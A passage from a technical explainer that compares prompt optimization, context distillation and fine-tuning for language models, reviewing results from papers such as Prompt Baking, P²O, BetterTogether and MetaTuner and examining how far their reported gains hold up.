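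The student also learns a step slowly under reverse KL if it hardly ever takes that step. Suppose p\* instructs the model to run a trial query first, and the teacher gives that step's opening token a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the token's raw score is about 0.9 in magnitude. For reverse KL it is about 0.009, because the signal is multiplied by the student's probability. Ye and colleagues compute the divergence over only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so a sufficiently unlikely token would be left out. A developer whose p\* works by introducing a new strategy may need to start with some teacher-written examples.

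### Why distillation aims at parity

The loss is zero only when the student gives every response the same probability as the prompted teacher, so a student with zero loss has the same score as the teacher. If the teacher answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a student that reaches 95% has a positive loss, and further training would push it back towards 80% because distillation also trains the student to copy the teacher's mistakes.

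A distilled student can still outperform the prompted original if the developer trains it further on correct answers or rewards, or uses a larger model as the teacher. Otherwise, any gain has to be a side effect of imperfect training. For example, the student might give the teacher's most likely answer more often than the teacher does, which helps on questions where that answer is usually right. It might also follow the required output format more consistently, or do better because its input is shorter.

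So distillation alone does not guarantee that the model will do no worse than prompting. At best, a distilled student starts near the prompted baseline, and the developer has to measure the gap between them.

### Can fixed weights replace a prompt?

It isn't obvious that one set of weights could reproduce a prompt's effect on every question. Work from 2025 gives an exact answer for one token at a time.

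A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text, and a feed-forward network then processes the resulting vector. The prompt affects the current token through attention, by changing the vector that reaches the network. Call this vector $z$ without the prompt and $z_C$ with it, and let $W$ be the network's first weight matrix. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a small change to $W$ can stand in for the prompt. In the form that Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, give for current architectures, the change is

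$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by the unprompted vector gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,z = Wz + W(z_C - z)\frac{z^\top z}{\|z\|^2} = W z_C$$

Without the prompt, the changed matrix $W$ produces what the original matrix would have produced with the prompt present. The change to $W$ has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. A second correction accounts for the part of the signal that bypasses the network.

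Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to whole models and tested it on Gemma 3 1B, using a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and recomputed the weights at every step, and the model chose the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. At lower numerical precision, the simplest version matched 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them.

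But the formula contains $z$, so every token needs its own $\Delta W$, and computing it requires running the model with the prompt first. A fixed replacement $D$ would have to satisfy

$$D z_i = W(z_{C,i} - z_i)$$

for every token $i$ of every question. If the vectors have length $d$, then $d$ independent conditions determine $D$ completely, and it can meet any others only by luck. Training can change every layer at once, so this doesn't prove that fixed weights must fail. Goldwaser and colleagues say only that their updates don't immediately yield one that works for every query.

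*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) collects the corrections for many representative tokens and finds the single correction that fits them with the smallest squared error. The vector part of this correction is the average of the collected vectors. If p\* pushes the model one way on questions about dates and the opposite way on questions about prices, those pushes cancel in the average. The matrix part can have different effects on different inputs, which recovers some of the distinction. A prompt that sets one tone throughout should therefore be easier to write into the weights than one with a different rule for each table.

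### How much accuracy a small divergence allows

Since the student will rarely match the teacher exactly, the company needs to know how much a remaining divergence could cost. *Pinsker's inequality* gives a limit. For any event, such as "the query returns the right rows", the probabilities under two distributions can differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Averaging over questions, and writing $\varnothing$ for no prompt,

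$$\big|J(\theta, \varnothing) - J(\theta_0, p^*)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The bound holds for the KL divergence in either direction. If the divergence averages 0.02 nats per full response (nats are the units used with natural logarithms), the bound is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so accuracy could be up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than the teacher's. To guarantee a change of no more than two points, the company would need a divergence of at most 0.0008 nats.

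Training software usually reports the average loss per token, which is far smaller than the total over a response. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response, which gives a bound of 50 points. For responses of that length, the 10-point guarantee requires an average of at most 0.00004 nats per token.

The bound can be nearly tight. In the earlier SQL example, the prompted model was right 80% of the time and the student 50%, with a divergence of 0.193. Pinsker's inequality limits the accuracy gap to 31 points, and the actual gap was 30. In other cases the bound is very loose, because a student that formats its queries differently could diverge greatly from the prompted model and still have exactly the same accuracy.

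A company with a selection set learns more from scoring the student on it than from the bound. The bound is still useful because estimating the divergence doesn't require correct answers, and one estimate covers every pass-or-fail test, including whether the model refuses to delete data. But the estimate has to use the kind of questions users will ask, and it has to include all the tokens, not just the 256 most likely.

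### Does the student match its teacher?

Ye and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with reverse KL on maths problems, two text-based games, medical questions and harmful-post detection. Each student learned from a frozen copy of itself.

For the maths and games, the prompt was a list of lessons the model had written. It attempted 30 problems one after another and, without seeing the answers, noted a general lesson from each. Repeating this produced 300 candidate lists. In one set of experiments, the researchers did a simple prompt search by picking the list that scored best on validation problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved or games won, and the score on IF-Eval, an unrelated test of instruction following.

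| Model and task | Original, no prompt | Original, prompted | Student, off-policy | Student, on-policy | IF-Eval, original → on-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 → 80.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 67.3 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 82.8 → 82.4 |

Frozen Lake is a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Two further experiments used randomly chosen lists. Including the six on medical and safety questions, there were 11 settings. Both the on-policy and off-policy students beat the prompted teacher in all 11, the on-policy student by 1.9 to 13.6 points. On IF-Eval, the on-policy students stayed within 0.6 points of the original, while the off-policy students lost up to 2.2 points.

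These results look better than parity, but some of the margin probably comes from how the researchers chose checkpoints. In the maths and game experiments, they saved a checkpoint every two steps for 50 steps and reported the one with the highest *test* accuracy. With 128 games, each score has a standard error of about four points, so choosing the best of 25 checkpoints could add several points by chance. The maths test had 1,000 problems, so its scores were less noisy, but the gains were only about two points.

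Selection can't be the whole explanation. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeated the game experiments, always using the last checkpoint and averaging over ten random seeds for play. The student won 21.4% of Sokoban games, compared with 18.2% for the prompted original, and 31.1% of Frozen Lake games, compared with 23.8%. They argue that the student practises on game positions the teacher never learned from, and that the teacher's probabilities act as a detailed reward. Their student also trained against ten lists of lessons in random order, so it may have combined advice that no single prompt contained.

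The advantage disappeared when the prompt was poor. Given raw records of earlier games instead of lessons, the original model won 10.9% of its games. The student won 7.8%, barely more than the 7.5% the original model won without a prompt.

#### A less favourable replication

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the code, data splits and game settings of Ye and colleagues, but averaged the last three checkpoints. The teacher and student were the same model in 12 of its settings. In ten of those, the student without the prompt scored below the original model with the prompt, usually by about two points and in one game by 12 points.

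On the medical and safety questions, six combinations of model and task appear in both papers:

| Model and task | Prompted original (Ye) | Student (Ye) | Prompted original (Wang) | Student (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 66.4 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 52.6 | 62.3 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 75.3 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
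| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 69.5 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 72.7 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

Wang and colleagues optimized a system prompt for each model, and in every row their prompted original scores higher than the first paper's. Their students beat the prompted original only once. On medical questions, the two Llama 3.1 students scored almost the same, although their teachers were seven points apart. This suggests that much of the improvement in the first paper came from practice on the task, which can help more when the prompt is weak, and that a strong prompt is harder to match.

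The two papers' results aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps instead of 50, and their *unprompted* Llama 3.2 scored 60.8% on the safety test, compared with 30.7% in the earlier paper, so the scoring or the input format must have differed too. A two-point gap on about 500 questions also means little by itself. But p\* is by definition the strongest prompt available, so a company that distills it should probably expect the less favourable pattern and would do well to keep the prompted original among its candidates.

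Both groups kept the teacher frozen for their main results. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher's weights change along with the student's, the Sokoban score fell from 53.9% to 18.8%. A teacher updated this way drifts with the student, so training no longer keeps either one close to the original prompted model.

### Putting the prompt back

The distilled student can also be given p\*, in the hope that the effects of distillation and prompting add up. Bhargava and colleagues found that this often worked. On GSM8K, their student, given the original worked examples again, scored 1.4 points above Meta's published result for the same model and examples.

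Wang and colleagues found the opposite in most cases. In eight of their 14 settings, giving the student the prompt again lowered its accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on medical questions fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, and it got 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt wrong with it. They call this percentage *harm*. Harm was highest on Frozen Lake, at 41.2%, but the model sampled its moves at random in the games, so replaying them without the prompt would also have turned some wins into losses.

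The prompt still helped in a few settings, mostly where the student hadn't fully absorbed it. A 1.7-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher won 73.4% of Frozen Lake games without the prompt and 86.5% with it.

This can happen because the distillation loss compares the *unprompted* student with the teacher and does not constrain what the student does when given p\*. The weight changes from training also affect how the model responds to the prompt.

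The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, *No-Context Anchoring*, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)]\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p^*, x)\big)$$

Here sg means training treats the unprompted output as fixed, so this term can only move the student's prompted output towards its unprompted output. The term reuses the responses from the main loss and needs one extra pass through the model per step. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average across all 14 fell by 7.2 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%.

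Pinsker's inequality also applies to this term. It limits how much accuracy can change when the prompt is added back, and so limits how much the prompt can help. In the Frozen Lake setting where the prompt had helped, anchoring lowered the score with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

All of these are single training runs. The difference from *Prompt Baking* could come from the prompts, which were worked examples there and mostly instructions here, or from training off-policy with a small adapter instead of on-policy with all the weights. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

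An evaluator could test three systems: the original model with p\*, the student without p\*, and the student with p\*. In eight of the 12 same-model settings, the original with p\* beat the student both with and without the prompt.

### What the teacher is allowed to know

Some developers go beyond advice and give the teacher the worked solution to each problem, which the student never gets. The teacher is then almost always right, but it doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

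Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. All five did worse on competition maths after distillation than before, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

To find the cause, they trained the same small model with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student improved to 39.2% when the teacher received only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also received the solution. Both runs used on-policy training and limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so neither of these caused the drop.

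Kaur and colleagues trace the damage to the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe". A model without the solution uses these words when it checks its work or tries another approach. A teacher that has the solution gives them a low probability, so the student learns to avoid them. The trained models wrote shorter responses. They did as well as the originals or better when the limit was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 or more, the originals used the extra space to correct themselves, and the trained models' advantage disappeared or reversed.

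The harm was milder when the teacher received only the final answer. This suggests that an ordinary p\*, which contains no answers, should be safer still. In the maths experiments of Wang and colleagues, the prompt gave general advice about solving problems. Distillation raised the scores of two reasoning models by one or two points over the unprompted originals, but the students still scored about one or two points below the prompted originals.

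In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of context directly. Their student models translated English logic puzzles into formal logic, and a solver then worked out the answer. The teacher, a larger model, received either the correct translation of each puzzle or one general instruction of a sentence or two, such as to use one fixed name for each concept. The researchers measured the chance that four sampled answers would all be right.

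Giving the teacher the instruction about names worked about as well as giving it correct translations on the data set used for training. On the other data sets, the instruction did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 points. In one comparison, the student was trained on puzzles from ProofWriter and tested on ProverQA. It scored 14.2 points lower with correct translations than with no extra context in distillation, and 4.4 points higher with the instruction. The instruction also applies to new puzzles, unlike a translation, which is specific to one puzzle.

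The same instructions were nearly useless as prompts for the student. The instruction about names lowered the student's ProverQA score by 2.0 points when put directly into its input, but giving it to a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised the distilled student's score by 13.0 points compared with distillation without it. So a prompt search on a small model can reject a prompt that would have greatly improved that model through distillation from a larger teacher. Because the gains also depend on the larger teacher, they are weak evidence about whether a model can beat its own prompted baseline.

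### P²O: using prompts to solve hard training problems

Distillation can produce a model that outperforms the prompted one if the developer adds a reward. Reinforcement learning gets no training signal from problems the model never solves, but a prompt that produces occasional successes gives it something to reward.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P²O*, build a training loop on this idea. Each pass through the training problems goes as follows:

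1. The model makes six attempts at each problem. A problem with no more than one success counts as hard.
2. GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, searches for templates that help the current model with the hard problems.
3. On the next pass, the model attempts those problems with the templates in its input, and a checker marks the answers.
4. Training makes the successful answers more likely *without* the template.

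For a hard problem $x$, with $\tilde{x}$ for the version containing a template, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[A(x, \tilde{y})\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big]$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage over the others in its group. The model writes $\tilde{y}$ with the template in front of it, but the gradient raises the probability of $\tilde{y}$ given the bare problem. BetterTogether makes a similar swap in its fine-tuning data. P²O also ignores any token whose probability differs too much between the two versions, as it would if the answer referred to the template.

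The training objective has no term that pulls the model back towards the prompted teacher's success rate. Wrong answers get a negative advantage, so the model can do better than the prompted version that produced its training data.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems from the DeepMath collection and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 45.9%. It reached 54.8% with GRPO and 63.0% with P²O. GRPO with two extra attempts per problem, which matches the compute used by the prompt search, reached 54.9%. In five other comparisons, with a larger model or different training sets, P²O beat GRPO by 3.9 to 6.1 points. None of the models were given a template at test time.

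Most of the benefit depends on leaving the template out of the input when computing the update. Training on $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$ lowered the score from 65.2% to 55.6%, below GRPO's 60.5%. That model had learned to solve hard problems with a template in its input but was tested without one.

The templates themselves helped less than one might expect. At the end of the first pass, Lu and colleagues retried 1,980 problems that the model had found hard during it. The success rate was 47.7% without templates and 53.0% with them. On the 559 problems that the model failed in all six new attempts without a template, the success rate with templates was 14%. But six more attempts without a template would also have solved some of these problems, since the model had failed a few of them through bad luck.

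Better prompts didn't lead to better students when Lu and colleagues compared templates that Qwen3-4B had written for itself with templates from Kimi-K2, a much stronger model. After the first pass, Kimi-K2's templates averaged 24.4% on held-out hard problems, and Qwen3-4B's own averaged 16.2%. But the final model scored 57.9% in the run that used Kimi-K2's templates and 64.2% in the run that used its own. They attribute this to the stronger model's templates producing reasoning too far from what the small model would write unaided, so that less of it carries over once the template is removed. A company that plans to remove the prompt should therefore distill several good prompts and compare the resulting students, instead of assuming that p\* will produce the best one.

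The P²O results don't include the untrained model with its best template, so they don't show whether P²O beats prompting. A template would have to add 17 points to match the trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath. Templates added only five points on the hard training problems, but GEPA generated them for a few difficult cases at a time, and nobody searched for one prompt that would do well on the benchmarks.

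## Experiments combining prompt optimization with supervised fine-tuning

BetterTogether alternates prompt search with fine-tuning. Unlike the P²O experiments, its tests include the model with an optimized prompt and no further training. Soylu and colleagues compared the method with prompt search alone and fine-tuning alone, using three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) and three tasks, with three runs of each combination.

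### How BetterTogether works

The prompt search selects worked examples for the prompt. The model attempts some training questions, and the search keeps the transcripts that end in a correct answer. The search then tests six candidate prompts, each with up to three of these transcripts as examples, and returns the one that scores best on validation questions.

The weight search trains a LoRA adapter on the model's own correct transcripts, this time drawn from every training question.

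HotPotQA is the most elaborate of the three tasks. The model has to find facts in five million Wikipedia abstracts, so the program calls the model three times, twice to write a search query and once to answer. HotPotQA and GSM8K each had 1,000 training questions and well over 1,000 test questions. The Iris task, in which the model predicts a flower's species from four measurements, had only 50 training questions and 50 test questions.

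The table shows average test accuracy in percent. P is a prompt search, W is a weight search, and the arrows show their order.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | P | W | P→P | P→W | W→P | P→W→P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotPotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| Mistral, Iris | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 30.7 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
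| Llama 2, HotPotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama 2, Iris | 0.0 | 56.7 | – | 64.0 | 26.7 | – | 65.3 |
| Llama 3, HotPotQA | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3, Iris | 48.0 | 79.3 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

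Prompt search alone beat weight search alone in all eight cases that have both scores. In the ninth, Llama 2 with the plain prompt produced too few correct transcripts to train on. Its score of zero probably means the checker rejected the format of its answers, since guessing among three species would be right about a third of the time.

### Fine-tuning after a prompt search

Fine-tuning after the prompt search (P→W) scored lower than the prompt search alone in six of the nine cases, but higher than the untrained model with the plain prompt in eight. On Iris, each model's three P→W runs all scored below its worst run of prompt search alone.

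The likely cause is the swap to a plain prompt for training, described earlier. The paper doesn't explicitly state which prompt the fine-tuned model used at test time. In the preprint's pseudocode, the final prompt search starts from the optimized prompts, but in the version Soylu and colleagues published at EMNLP, it starts from the original ones. The scores also suggest that the model used the plain prompt, since Llama 3's final score on Iris was within four points of its plain-prompt score before fine-tuning.

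If so, fine-tuning served the same purpose as context distillation, and it mostly succeeded on HotPotQA. Mistral's score rose from 17.2% to 36.3%, slightly above the original model's score with the prompt, and Llama 3 recovered about three quarters of the 15 points that the prompt had added.

There may have been too little training on Iris. Llama 3 would have classified about 40 of the 50 training flowers correctly with its optimized prompt, leaving about 40 transcripts for fine-tuning. Five passes over 40 transcripts in batches of eight come to 25 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The same calculation for GSM8K gives nearly 500 updates.

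The prompt search still improved the training data. The W and P→W runs both trained under a plain prompt, but the P→W runs used transcripts generated with the optimized prompt. P→W scored higher in all eight cases with results for both, by 7.8 points on average. If both used the plain prompt at test time, the whole gain came from the data. Part of the gain may have come from having more correct transcripts to train on. Llama 2 answered 13% of HotPotQA test questions correctly with the plain prompt and 33% with the optimized one, so the optimized prompt probably yielded more than twice as many correct transcripts.

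### What a second prompt search adds

Searching for a prompt again after fine-tuning (P→W→P) recovered the performance lost on Iris. The three-step sequence scored higher than a single prompt search in five cases, lower in three and the same in one, with an average gain of one point.

For a company deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning, a second prompt search without it (P→P) is also a relevant comparison. Over the nine cases, P→P averaged 52.0% and P→W→P averaged 51.8%. Iris makes both averages unreliable, since prompt search alone with Llama 3 scored 62%, 96% and 80% on it in three runs. Without Iris, P→W→P leads by one point, entirely because of HotPotQA, where it averaged 39.7% against 37.6% for P→P. On GSM8K both averaged 50.0%.

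The HotPotQA gain looks real for two of the models, Mistral and Llama 2, because every three-step run with them beat every run of a single prompt search. HotPotQA was the only task with several model calls per question. Fine-tuning may help more on such tasks, but one task is too few to tell.

Soylu and colleagues report that a combined strategy scored highest in seven of the nine cases, with no one combination a clear winner. This is weaker evidence for combining than it seems, because fine-tuning alone was never competitive, which in most cases left three combined strategies against two prompt-only ones. If all five were equally good and their scores were independent, a combined strategy would still score highest in at least seven cases about one time in five. Taking the best of the three combinations on the test set also favors the combined strategies, since a developer would have to choose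 one before seeing the test scores.

The weight search was also narrow. It adapted only two kinds of attention matrix and used one learning rate for every model and task. Soylu and colleagues acknowledge that a better fine-tuning method might remove the need for prompt optimization.

### The current version has a fallback

BetterTogether is now part of DSPy, a software library for building and optimizing programs that call language models. The current version scores the original program and the result of every step on a validation set, then returns the program with the highest score. Ties go to the earlier program, so BetterTogether once again falls back to the original prompted program when no step scores higher.

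With accurate scores, this rule would have returned the prompted original model in four of the nine P→W→P runs (Mistral on Iris and Llama 3 on all three tasks) and a fine-tuned model in the other five.

Validation is on by default, but if a developer turns it off, the program returns whatever the last step produced. If the developer supplies no validation set, DSPy holds out 10% of the training data. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 100 for validation, which is enough to catch a collapse like the one on Iris but far too few to detect a gain of one or two points.

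By default, DSPy also seems to give the prompt optimizer the same validation set it uses to compare the steps, which inflates the prompted original model's score unless the developer gives the optimizer a separate set.

The handling of the prompt has also changed. By default, DSPy's fine-tuning code leaves the optimized prompt's worked examples in the program it returns, so after P→W the fine-tuned model still has them in its input. A developer left a comment at that point in the code asking what the correct behaviour is. A company using this default should check that its training text contains the same examples.

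The prompt that the 2024 experiment used at test time can't be determined from DSPy's current code, because DSPy overhauled its fine-tuning code in the same release that added BetterTogether, according to the release notes.

DSPy's *Optimizers*, a guide to choosing among the library's methods, describes the gain from fine-tuning over its best prompt optimizers as "usually small and sometimes negative". It suggests BetterTogether for people who have already tried prompt optimization and fine-tuning separately and think the gains might add up.

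### A later test with a stronger model

*Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*, from the data and AI company Databricks, tested supervised fine-tuning and prompt optimization on extracting structured records from business documents, some over 100 pages long. On a subset of the company's benchmark, fine-tuning alone raised GPT-4.1's score by 1.9 points, and prompt optimization with GEPA alone raised it by 2.1. Running GEPA on the fine-tuned model brought the total gain to 4.8 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

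This was a W→P sequence. DSPy's documentation cites the result in support of combining the methods and lists P→W first among the common strategies, but the Databricks team did not report a P→W run. The result therefore supports searching for a new prompt after fine-tuning, but does not show whether fine-tuning from the best prompt helps.

It is also unclear how far to trust a gain of this size, because the write-up reports no error bars or repeated runs and has no control with a second round of GEPA on the original model. It is not an independent replication of the BetterTogether paper, since Omar Khattab co-wrote both.

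Databricks estimated that GPT-4.1 with GEPA's prompt was about 20% cheaper to run than the fine-tuned version, and that combining the two cost about 22% more than fine-tuning alone. This implies that the combination costs roughly 50% more than GEPA alone, for 2.7 extra points. A cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, used only an optimized prompt and did slightly better than the combination at a fifteenth of the cost.

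### MetaTuner: a prompt and an adapter for every question

BetterTogether finds one prompt for each step of a program and one set of weights. The method that Bo and colleagues propose, MetaTuner, generates a new prompt *and* a new LoRA adapter for each question. It uses two Qwen2.5 models, a generator and an answerer:

1. The generator reads the question together with a short starting prompt. Its early layers, called the shared encoder, turn this text into a matrix of numbers $h$.
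2. The generator's remaining layers use $h$ to write a more detailed prompt for this question.
3. A small network turns the same $h$ into the two matrices of a LoRA adapter.
4. The answerer, with the adapter added to its weights, receives the new prompt and the question and writes the answer.

For the adapter matrix $B$, the small network computes

$$B = \text{ReLU}(W_d\, h)\, W_u$$

where $W_d$ and $W_u$ are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $A$ has its own pair of learned matrices. The idea is that whatever the encoder learns about a question should help both the prompt and the adapter.

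Training has to get around the fact that a prompt is made of separate words, so no gradient can flow from the answer back through the choice of words. Bo and colleagues use a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \pi_{\theta(x)}(y \mid p_x, x) \;-\; \alpha \ln G(p_x^{+} \mid \tilde{p}, x)$$

Here $\theta(x)$ is the answerer's weights with the generated adapter, $p_x$ is the generated prompt, $G$ is the generator, and $\tilde{p}$ is the starting prompt. The first term rewards the correct answer $y$ and treats $p_x$ as fixed text. The second trains the generator to write prompts like $p_x^{+}$, which has already led to a correct answer. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

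#### Twenty training prompts

The HotpotQA test of different training prompts, described earlier, motivated MetaTuner. Bo and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass under each of twenty prompts, trying two learning rates.

Many of the twenty prompts fit the task badly. One asks the model to identify a place, another to work out a timeline, and another to summarize the main events, regardless of the question. The test therefore shows that a badly matched prompt can spoil fine-tuning. It did not include fine-tuning with a prompt chosen by an optimizer, which is the case relevant to a developer who has p\*.

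#### The main results

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models. CosmosQA is a set of reading questions that require common sense. For the separate methods, each cell shows the best result of four prompt optimizers or the best of four fine-tuning methods.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | HotpotQA | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 18.4 | 51.6 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| Best prompt optimizer | 32.7 | 75.1 | 43.9 | 84.8 |
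| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.3 | 61.4 | 43.2 | 82.7 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 43.8 | 63.7 | 45.9 | 87.9 |
| BetterTogether | 41.6 | 67.9 | 52.3 | 89.8 |
| MetaTuner, after warm-up only | 45.3 | 77.5 | 52.2 | 90.1 |
| MetaTuner, trained jointly | 48.7 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 92.3 |

These runs, on newer models, are the closest thing to an independent replication of BetterTogether. MetaTuner beat the best separate method in all eight comparisons, including those with 3-billion-parameter models, but BetterTogether did so in only four. Bo and colleagues' statement that the combined methods consistently beat the separate ones therefore holds only for MetaTuner. On GSM8K with the larger model, BetterTogether scored seven points lower than the same model did with OPRO's prompt and no fine-tuning.

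In additional tests on MATH with two Llama models and a Mistral model, BetterTogether beat the best fine-tuning method by only two or three problems out of 450.

A prompt search can also contribute almost nothing. Bo and colleagues tested three models on chess positions with a checkmate in one move. No prompt optimizer got any model above 1.5%, so a developer who starts from p\* on a task like this starts from almost zero. Supervised fine-tuning reached between 13.7% and 18.9%. BetterTogether added less than a percentage point to the best fine-tuning method, and MetaTuner added between one and three.

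#### Where MetaTuner's lead comes from

MetaTuner gained most of its lead on GSM8K before joint training began. In the warm-up, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned the answerer on correct answers and separately trained the generator to write prompts. Running one after the other gave 77.5%. Joint training, the new part of the method, added 1.4 points.

It added more elsewhere, up to six points on MATH with the smaller model, and the average gain across all eight cases was about three points. Removing the shared encoder or either half of the joint loss lowered scores by only about a point on average.

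The warm-up pair scored 16 points higher than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The obvious difference is the generated prompt, which can partly solve the problem. For a question about a square whose sides change length, the 7B generator writes instructions to calculate the new dimensions, then both areas, then the percentage decrease. This plan is specific to one problem and requires an extra pass by a second model, whereas OPRO has to find a single instruction that suits every problem.

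Formatting may also account for some of the gap. In one worked example from MATH, a model fine-tuned with DPO, another of the baselines, is given only the question. It finds the right value but doesn't present it in the required format. MetaTuner's prompt for the same problem specifies the format. Fine-tuning with a prompt that did the same might have easily recovered some of those points.

#### Unequal budgets

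Some methods in the table had more outside help than others. Proprietary models wrote the prompts for OPRO and CFPO, while the other two prompt optimizers used Qwen2.5. MetaTuner's warm-up also used a leading proprietary model, and trained the generator on the model's prompts that led to correct answers. BetterTogether's prompt search, as Bo and colleagues describe it, only selects worked examples from the training data. BetterTogether may therefore have lost to OPRO on GSM8K more because its prompt search was weaker than because of any problem with combining prompt optimization and fine-tuning.

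MetaTuner doesn't seem to depend heavily on the proprietary outside model. With the smaller Qwen on MATH, replacing that outside model with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen lowered the final score from 41.3% to 40.0%, though the replacement was still much larger than the model being fine-tuned.

MetaTuner also uses more compute. Training the 7B version on MATH took about five hours on two GPUs, compared with three to three and a half for the fine-tuning methods that Bo and colleagues timed. The average time to answer a question rose from 0.41 to 0.98 seconds. Bo and colleagues also tuned six of MetaTuner's settings, with up to five options each, and it is unclear whether they tuned the baselines as thoroughly.

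A variant that uses less compute groups similar test questions into clusters and reuses one prompt and adapter for each cluster. With 50 clusters, the 7B model's MATH score fell from 48.7% to 45.6%, and its lead over the best ordinary fine-tuning method fell from 4.9 points to 1.8. With 450 test problems, a 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment trains with a strong optimizer's prompt kept in the input, which would be the most useful run for the company with the SQL task. On GSM8K, this run would start at 75.1% with OPRO's prompt and would need four more points to match MetaTuner, while using the same prompt and adapter for every question.

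## Experiments alternating prompt search with online reinforcement learning

In the supervised experiments, the model learned from transcripts that the developer collected before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates during training, so a better prompt can improve the training data throughout the run. Each update may also change which prompt works best. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried both searching for a prompt once before training and alternating between prompt search and training.

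### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Several of these experiments use GEPA, the optimizer in which a language model reads transcripts and revises the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues didn't want it to revise only the prompt with the best average, because every later prompt would then descend from the same one. GEPA picks a prompt to revise as follows:

1. For each validation question, it finds the prompts with the highest score.
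2. Among these, it drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every question and better on some.
3. It draws one of the remaining prompts at random. A prompt's chance is proportional to the number of questions on which it is among the best.

Suppose the SQL company has one prompt that solves 62% of its questions and another that solves 45% but is the only one to get fiscal quarters right. GEPA keeps the weaker prompt among the candidates it samples from, and can build on it or merge its advice with the stronger prompt's.

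Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on each of six tasks, using 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by 20% on its best task, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

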